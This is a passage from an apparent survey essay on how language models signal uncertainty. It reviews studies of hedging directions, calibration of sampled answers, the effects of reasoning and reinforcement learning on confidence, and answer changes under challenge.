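The model's default of declining to answer seems to depend on the chat format. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the plain sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball" and explained the game. The name was just as unfamiliar as before, but the prompt lacked the dialogue format that favours abstaining. The convention account can explain the default, since the model learned from its training examples that an assistant in a dialogue may decline. But the internal-state account better explains the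 exceptions, because recognising a particular name overrides the default.

In the same model, policy refusals seem to require a sign of harm, whereas the "can't answer" features are active unless something suppresses them. Features for specific dangers, such as bombs, activate more general features for harmful requests, which then lead to a refusal. Post-training appears to have combined many separate concepts of harm into these general features.

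The two routes could still share later steps, since both receive input from features for dialogue and both often lead to replies that begin with "I apologize". Activating the known-answer features during a harmful request would test this directly. If the model then complied, the two kinds of refusal would have more in common than their triggers suggest.

### A direction for sounding unsure

A model can also answer a question but sound unsure. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that one direction in a model's activations controls much of how uncertain its answers sound. They had a large Llama model rate how uncertain other chat models' answers sounded. They then took the average activations for questions with uncertain-sounding answers and subtracted the average for questions with confident-sounding ones. Adding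 the resulting vector made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A vector computed from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

If models used this direction to express their own uncertainty, their answers should sound less certain when their sampled answers vary more. The correlation between the two was modest in the three smaller models and higher in Llama 3.1 70B. *MetaFaith* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between how decisive models sound and how confident they are.

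Ji and colleagues then tried to strengthen the connection between an answer's wording and its sampling spread. When the spread was higher than the wording suggested, they added the vector in proportion to the gap. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions, before and after the adjustment.

| Model | Correlation with sampling spread | Confident errors | Abstentions | Right answers |
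|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 → 0.55 | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 → 0.60 | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 → 0.76 | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Every model made fewer confident errors but also gave slightly fewer right answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points. About 6.7 points of this drop came from fewer wrong answers, mainly because the model abstained instead, and the other 3.4 came from wrong answers that now contained a hedge. The same direction can therefore produce both hedges and abstentions.

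However, part of the improvement had little to do with the direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, random vectors of the same strength reduced confident errors from 32.4% to 28.0% on average, more than two-fifths of the full effect. Disturbing the model's activations may be enough to make some of its answers less confident.

The low initial correlations also partly reflect how Ji and colleagues measured uncertainty. A model that says "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, but its sampled answers all agree, so this counts as a mismatch. This matters most on PopQA, where Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 43% of questions and the correlation was only 0.05, compared with 5% and 0.59 on TriviaQA.

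The adjustment also needed information from outside the model's normal processing, because the researchers measured the spread across many generated answers. When they instead estimated both kinds of uncertainty from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the question, confident errors fell to 26.8%, only slightly below the figure for random vectors. The activations contained some of the necessary information, but this test gives little evidence that it was enough to correct the model's tone.

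### Certainty as the default in Qwen3-4B

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) compared hedges, abstention and numerical confidence in one small model, Qwen3-4B. They used 450 short stories, each followed by a question. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the reader learns only that it is not in the white one. The model should say that the pencil "might" be in the blue box, answer "I don't know" or give a confidence below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the story left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when tested on hedges, 27% when tested on abstention and 80% when tested on numerical confidence.

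Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Suppressing them in cases the model had handled correctly reduced the share of suitably uncertain answers from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 leading features for certainty did not change answers that expressed certainty. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small set of features overrides it.

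They then strengthened the uncertainty features in cases where the model had been wrongly certain.

| Form of expression | Errors corrected at three times the normal strength |
|---|---|
| Hedges | About 94% of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 30 of 82 |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 1 of 241 |

The researchers chose these features for their effect on "might" and "could", so the corrected abstentions show that the features do more than promote particular words. The features barely affected the confidence scores because the model already assigned an average probability of 95% to a score of 5. A model's hedging can therefore be inconsistent with its numerical confidence on the same question.

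The uncertainty in these stories comes from their premises, not from gaps in the model's knowledge. The experiment shows how the model expresses uncertainty it can infer from a text, but not that the same features respond when the model cannot recall someone's birthday.

The default is the reverse of that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines unless it recognises a name. The tasks differ, but so does the post-training, which could plausibly produce opposite defaults if one developer rewarded caution and the other rewarded direct answers.

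### When a model forms its stated confidence

A model that answers a question and then rates its confidence might work out the rating only when asked, or it might form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They focused on the line break immediately after the answer. When the model processes that line break, it cannot use later text, including the request for a rating, so any assessment there must have formed without the request.

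Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, and its effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of steering at the last token before the rating. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. The researchers also copied activations from the line break after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence answer. This lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer had not changed, and the reverse swap raised it.

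In another test, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the model from attending to particular tokens when it stated its confidence. Blocking the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a neighbouring token used as a control. Blocking the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment instead of re-examining its answer. The difference between 21% and 10% is not large, though, and the researchers allow that the confidence rating may also draw on information through other routes.

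The stored assessment contains more information than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers interpret the extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence predicted correctness less accurately than the answer's average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra information may reflect the model's willingness to stand by its answer, which the earlier follow-up on abstention also found in verbal confidence.

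These results count against the idea that a model merely chooses a number that suits the conversation. They don't show what the stored state represents, because the rare-topic confound also affects the swaps. Swapping activations between right and wrong answers about equally famous people would reduce the confound.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied why the confidence a model states often doesn't match its accuracy. They trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's activations. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state when asked only for a rating. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation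 on new questions, and the second explained up to 85%.

The probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer, so activations can change along one without changing along the other. A model can therefore sound more certain without becoming more likely to be right.

Two quantities can still be correlated when their directions are at right angles, just as a traveller on a north-east road moves north and east at once. Miao and Ungar also measured the correlation between combinations of several directions for each quantity. The highest value was 0.40, and most layers fell between 0.23 and 0.36. Accuracy and stated confidence therefore seem to be weakly connected in the model, which fits the modest correlations that Ji and colleagues found.

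The angle also depends on the prompt and the method. Miao and Ungar compared average activations for high and low values of each quantity. The cosine similarity reached +0.26 when the prompt only asked the model to rate its confidence, but −0.63 when it also told the model to solve the problem. The wording of the request is a more likely cause than their suggestion that reasoning interferes with the confidence signal. The prompt asked for the rating first, and they say they took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

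Their steering experiment avoids the rare-topic confound by giving the model the same question with 11 different instructions, ranging from a warning that it was probably wrong to encouragement to trust its reasoning. They built a vector from the resulting differences in the model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, average stated confidence on TriviaQA was 48% without steering, 18% after they subtracted the vector and 88% after they added it. But because the vector came from differences between instructions, it may represent a tone that the model adopts on request, which the convention account would lead us to expect.

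Vectors from base models also worked in the corresponding chat models. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 88%, which fell to 11% when the researchers subtracted the base model's vector. Base training therefore seems to create the direction, and post-training may change the model's usual position along it. The exact figures may be unreliable, since the paper gives two different averages, 48.5% and 18.7%, for unsteered Llama 3.1 8B on the same exam questions.

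Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer each rating. On mathematics problems, the average calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. As in Ji and colleagues' experiment, the researchers supplied a connection that was only weak in the model itself.

Training can also make a model's stated confidence better at predicting whether its answers are correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, studied Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence in about 98% of its trivia answers. Its stated confidence was almost useless for predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.55, while a probe of its activations reached 0.84. Cacioli fine-tuned the model to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers to a question were right, which raised the AUROC of its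 stated confidence to 0.77. Fine-tuning on the same confidence levels shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.50. Kang and colleagues found the same contrast between matched and random "I don't know" replies.

Cacioli's original plan had failed. It kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly, so almost all the training examples had high confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.51. In the later version, which was exploratory, the model stated almost no confidence levels other than 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

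*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined what such training changes inside Llama 3 8B. Before training, the model's average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points. Afterwards, the gap was less than 5. The main change was in the late layers, where the model converts its internal activity into a stated confidence, so the training seems to have taught the model to use information it already had.

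## Signs of uncertainty other than hedges

A model may name a minor painter's birthplace without any sign of doubt, yet name a different town each time someone asks. This spread across sampled answers reveals uncertainty, and it has the best evidence of any sign other than hedges. Researchers have also looked for uncertainty in repetition, fabrication, answer length and reversals of earlier answers.

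### One hundred answers to one question

Suppose we ask a model 100 times where the painter was born, and 60 answers name Lyon, 25 Dijon, 10 Nantes and 5 Lille. "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" are the same answer, so we first group the answers by meaning. The share of an answer $k$ is the total probability of every text $z$ that expresses it:

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z \text{ means } k} p(z \mid \text{question})$$

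The most common answer's share, here about 60%, is the model's *semantic confidence*. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 60%, and likewise at other levels.

Someone who asks only once cannot see that the answers vary. The reply has a 40% chance of naming a town other than Lyon, and it may be worded as firmly as one that names Lyon. Even asking three times may not reveal the variation, because all three answers would match about 23% of the time.

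Early work avoided having to group answers that mean the same thing. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found calibration that depended on showing the model lettered options. They did not expect calibration for free answers, because the probability of one answer is divided among phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

They did use repeated samples in another test, in which a model estimated the probability that one of its own answers was true. Its estimates improved when the prompt also included other answers it had given to the same question. The variation among its answers therefore contained information that the model did not fully use when it judged an answer alone.

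### Why next-token training can calibrate the spread

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a base model's spread might match its accuracy although nobody trained it to do so. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer a 70% share, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If the model gives the favourite a share $q$, its average loss on the choice between the favourite and everything else is

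$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.673 at $q = 0.6$, so the model could lower its loss by making every phrasing of its top answer less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

Texts that name a painter's birthplace usually name the right one, so a model's loss on that name depends on whether it has learned the birthplace, unlike its loss on the phrase "I do not know". The same training can therefore make the spread of a model's answers reflect what it knows, while its hedges follow textual convention.

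The adjustment also has to be easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make the answer "Lyon" less likely, it may have to change the probability of its opening word, before it has named any town. To do that, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to go on to name Lyon. It doesn't need to have learned where the painter was born to make this estimate.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could make the adjustment if the model had such estimates throughout its answer. They do not prove that training finds every easy improvement, although they give partial theoretical support for this. The full explanation is therefore a conjecture, but it predicts that base models should be calibrated when they can predict their own answers in advance, and that models may not be calibrated after reinforcement learning or when they reason step by step.

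### Tests of the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Each prompt began with five example answers, and the model then answered the question 50 times. In the factual tests, another language model grouped the answers by meaning.

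Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, so calibration may develop differently for the two kinds of answer.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism on school mathematics problems. They gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small add-on and trained it to predict the model's own distribution of answers from the question alone, for each of three reply styles (15 cases in total). Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on predicted poorly for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This is a correlation across a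 few related models, but the proposed mechanism explains it better than model size or subject would.

Even if a base model never hedges, its uncertainty can therefore still show in how much its answers to the same question vary. This may be true of the small base models whose answers rarely included admissions of ignorance, but hedge counts alone cannot confirm it. One way to check would be to group the Classical Chinese model's repeated answers to each question by meaning.

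Unlike the other signs in this section, spread is a property of the model's own probabilities, so it does not reflect a separate internal state. Convention cannot easily explain it, since a human writer usually gives only one birthplace. But a model could reproduce disagreement among writers. If 60% of web pages named Lyon and the rest Dijon, a model that had learned all of them might answer in those proportions.

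The theory also assumes that the training text is mostly right. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on questions about common misconceptions, because a model that has learned a widespread error should repeat it consistently. The rare-topic confound also remains, since a model could be well calibrated by giving varied answers about all obscure painters and consistent answers about all famous ones, without distinguishing the particular facts it has learned from those it hasn't.

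### How rewards narrow the spread

Reinforcement learning can instead favour giving the same answer every time. Suppose the shares in the painter example match each town's chance of being right, and a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one 0. A model that answers in those shares averages $0.6^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.05^2$, or about 0.44 points. A model that answers "Lyon" all 100 times averages 0.60, although that answer still has a 40% chance of being wrong.

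Post-trained models in the tests were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and one fine-tuned on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a third, trained further on preferences between replies, was much worse. This fits the theory's prediction, because the preference training did not minimise the loss on which the theory depends, but the result comes from a single family of models.

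Post-training may hide information about a model's uncertainty rather than remove it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but became fairly well calibrated after a single adjustment flattened all their probabilities. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning on example replies restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning.

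Developers could also use the spread of a model's sampled answers in training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that scores each sampled answer on its correctness and its consistency with the others. Training with this method changes how often the model gives each answer, whereas the fine-tuning methods that teach hedges mostly leave those frequencies unchanged.

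### How reasoning changes the spread

A model usually cannot predict its answer to a hard mathematics problem before it has worked through the steps, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration in such cases. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but not when they reasoned first. Since the models and problems were the same, the style of reply must have caused the difference.

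These base models were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, even when they gave it well below 100% of the time. An answer given 60% of the time could therefore be almost certain to be right, whereas for a calibrated model answering trivia, the same share would mean a 40% risk of error.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied models with reasoning training. Qwen3 has a setting that turns its reasoning on or off without changing its parameters. Althoubi had an 8-billion and a 32-billion-parameter version answer each problem eight times in both modes. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, he calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, were the same:

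$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number of them that are $a$. If three of five wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, $C$ is 8/20, or 0.4.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
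| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, 4 options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (exams, 10 options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes may have failed on different problems. When Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, the increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough data.

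Agreement between answers still predicted correctness well with reasoning, though somewhat less reliably than without it. On MATH-500, the AUROC for the smaller model was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without.

Another measure of confidence, the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer, was less robust. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when reasoning was on and other signals were taken into account. The reasoning has often settled the answer before the model writes it, so the probability may reflect only that the model is following that reasoning.

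### Errors that spread does not reveal

Some errors show no variation across repeated samples. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, posed 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then sampled three more answers to each question. All three extra answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

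Agreement among the samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, while the models' stated confidence reached 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, and three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement. The models had also been post-trained, which tends to make sampled answers less varied. Even so, the result gives reason not to treat a repeated answer as independent confirmation.

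Spread also depends on how someone words the question. Suppose a model answers "Lyon" 90% of the time to one wording and 30% of the time to another. The average share is 60%, as in the earlier example, but 100 samples from either wording would give a misleading figure. The variance of the answer (Lyon or not) divides into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.24}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.15}_{\text{within each wording}} + \underbrace{0.09}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

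More than a third of the variance comes from a change that should not affect the answer. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this calculation to free text and found that sampling answers to several paraphrases of a question separated right answers from wrong ones better than sampling the same number of answers to one wording. How much the answers to a single prompt vary therefore partly reflects how familiar its phrasing is.

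### Repetition and invention

Other signs can appear within a single output. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models write when they run out of facts. They used prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the start of a numbered list. The rings have only five colours, so a model that continues to 25 has to repeat itself or make up answers.

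In the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but share the same training data, small models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger models gave more correct answers and more invented ones. The same shift occurred during the training of a single model. Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated itself after its first few billion tokens, then gradually repeated itself less and gave more correct and invented answers.

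Ivgi and colleagues also asked models about people who do not exist, such as a made-up manga artist. Inventions made up about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% of those from larger ones, and none of the models abstained. Instruction-tuned models generally invented more than their base versions. Llama 3 70B was an exception. After tuning, it stopped early or changed the subject more often, but the facts it did give were about as unreliable as before.

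Within a single answer, a model may start a list with facts, then invent items and finally repeat itself. Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, reduces the repetition but increases the number of invented items. This makes the failure harder to spot, because a reader can see the same word repeated ten times but may not know that a plausible title is fictional.

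Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty through their choice of questions and did not measure it inside the models. The invented names show that the behaviour occurs when a model cannot have the answer, but they do not show which internal state produces it. Convention explains part of the result, because a model that has learned the form of a list will tend to produce 25 items after a heading that specifies 25. It explains the repetitions less well, since people rarely write lists that name the same colour over and over. A tendency to copy earlier text when no other continuation is likely seems to explain them better.

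Later work found a similar pattern in models that reason at length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at the same problems, adjusting for length. Wrong attempts repeated more five-word sequences on one reasoning task but not on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, so repetition is not a general sign of failure. On H-ARC, wrong attempts contained about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters.

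### Longer and vaguer answers

A model may also pad its reply when it lacks an answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), four models were more uncertain when their replies were longer. The study traces this to the first token of the reply. When the model is unsure, no informative word stands out, so it may pick a safe opening that repeats the question or drifts off topic, and then has to continue from there.

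This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. Complicated questions are often harder and also need longer answers. People also talk around questions they cannot answer, and models could have learned the habit from their writing. A stricter test would use questions with one-word answers and equally obscure subjects, then check whether replies get longer only when the model's probabilities are spread widely across possible answers.

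Uncertainty could also make answers less specific. If the four towns in the painter example were all in France, "in France" would be correct whichever town was right. A reward for correctness that ignored precision would favour this vaguer answer. The reader would see a confident, true statement with no sign that the model was uncertain about the town. Measuring the spread of the answers would not reveal the uncertainty either, because the vague answers would all agree.

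Llama 3 70B tends to end lists early, which may be an example of the opposite response to uncertainty, a shorter answer. But instruction tuning also teaches models when to stop, so its lists may be shorter because it learned how long a reply should be.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and longer working often predicts a wrong answer. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten sets of questions. For OpenThinker2-32B, ranking answers by reasoning length separated right from wrong with an average AUROC of 0.73. The model's stated confidence did about as well, and combining the two usually did better than either.

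Harder questions need more steps, which could explain why reasoning length predicts errors. Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty and found that length still predicted errors within each level. But the levels came from another model's ratings, which may miss what is hard for OpenThinker2.

The training method could also create the pattern. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token is penalized less when a wrong answer is long. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO and with a variant that lacks this bias. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.56 before training to 0.59 with both methods. The bias is therefore not necessary for the increase, though the increase was small.

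They concluded that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. Althoubi's results contradict this for open-ended mathematics. On MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.87 for models that reasoned and 0.88 for those that did not. He attributes the disagreement to the type of question, since the working varies much more in length on competition mathematics than on multiple-choice trivia.

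Devic and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" and "wait" often occur where many next tokens are plausible, which seems to make them a more direct sign of uncertainty. Counting these words predicted errors about as well as length did, but longer reasoning has room for more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi obtained an AUROC of 0.81 by counting hedges, but only 0.47 after removing the part that length could explain, so the hedges added nothing to a word count on that test.

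The same problem affects internal measures. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what a popular filter based on token probabilities detects is the length of the reasoning. In *U-Space* (2026), the typical wrong answer had 1.3 to 4.8 times as much reasoning as the typical right one, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. In the same study, lengthening the reasoning without adding any information that should change how sure a model is also shifted estimates of uncertainty.

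*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports little consistent relation between changes in the length of a model's reasoning and changes in its confidence, and the direction varied between models. Length can therefore predict errors across many questions without tracking the model's confidence on each one.

None of these experiments altered a model's confidence and then measured how long it reasoned. Kumaran and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether confidence signals lead reasoning models to backtrack or check a step. Another possible explanation is that models imitate their training text, in which people write longer solutions to harder problems.

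### Changing an answer when challenged

A model that is unsure of an answer should give it up more readily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this in Gemma 3 12B with questions about the latitude of cities. The model chose between two options, and the researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each, corrected for overconfidence. They then showed it advice from an invented second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy.

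If $c$ is the confidence in the first answer and $a$ is the adviser's accuracy, the chance that the first answer is right after the adviser disagrees is

$$P = \frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

This is below one half only when $a$ is greater than $c$. A model that followed the formula would therefore switch only if the adviser were more reliable than its own first answer. Gemma switched much more easily when its first answer was hidden from it.

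| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching makes sense | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma often deferred to an adviser who was right half the time, even though such advice provides no information when there are only two options. Doubt about the answer cannot explain this, but a habit of accepting corrections could, and a model might learn that habit from dialogues in which assistants apologise and agree. Still, Gemma abandoned most answers when its confidence was below the switching point and kept most when it was above, which a uniform habit would not produce.

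Gemma changed 39% of its answers after disagreement when its first answer was displayed, compared with 85% when it was hidden. Displaying the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. Persistence may therefore reflect what is in the conversation as well as what the model has learned.

Some changes of mind only reflect variation between sampled answers. When the first answer was hidden and the adviser offered no opinion, Gemma was just answering again, and its less confident answers were more likely to change. Advice had a separate effect, but the experiments did not manipulate confidence directly, and Gemma was probably less confident about obscure cities. A stronger test would steer Gemma's confidence before the advice arrived while keeping the city the same.

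### Calling for help

A model can also act on uncertainty without hedging by searching the web or calling another tool. The closest evidence is the abstention experiment in which less confident chat models deferred more often to an all-knowing adviser, but the prompt had told them to consult their own confidence.

A model could learn to search based on the type of question, such as those about prices or recent news, without tracking its own uncertainty. To test whether uncertainty also plays a role, researchers could first record which questions a model answers correctly without tools, then offer it a search engine. If it searched more often on the questions it had answered incorrectly, among questions of the same type and similar obscurity, convention would be a poor explanation. Researchers could then alter the model's confidence and measure how often it searches, which would show whether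 confidence affects searching.
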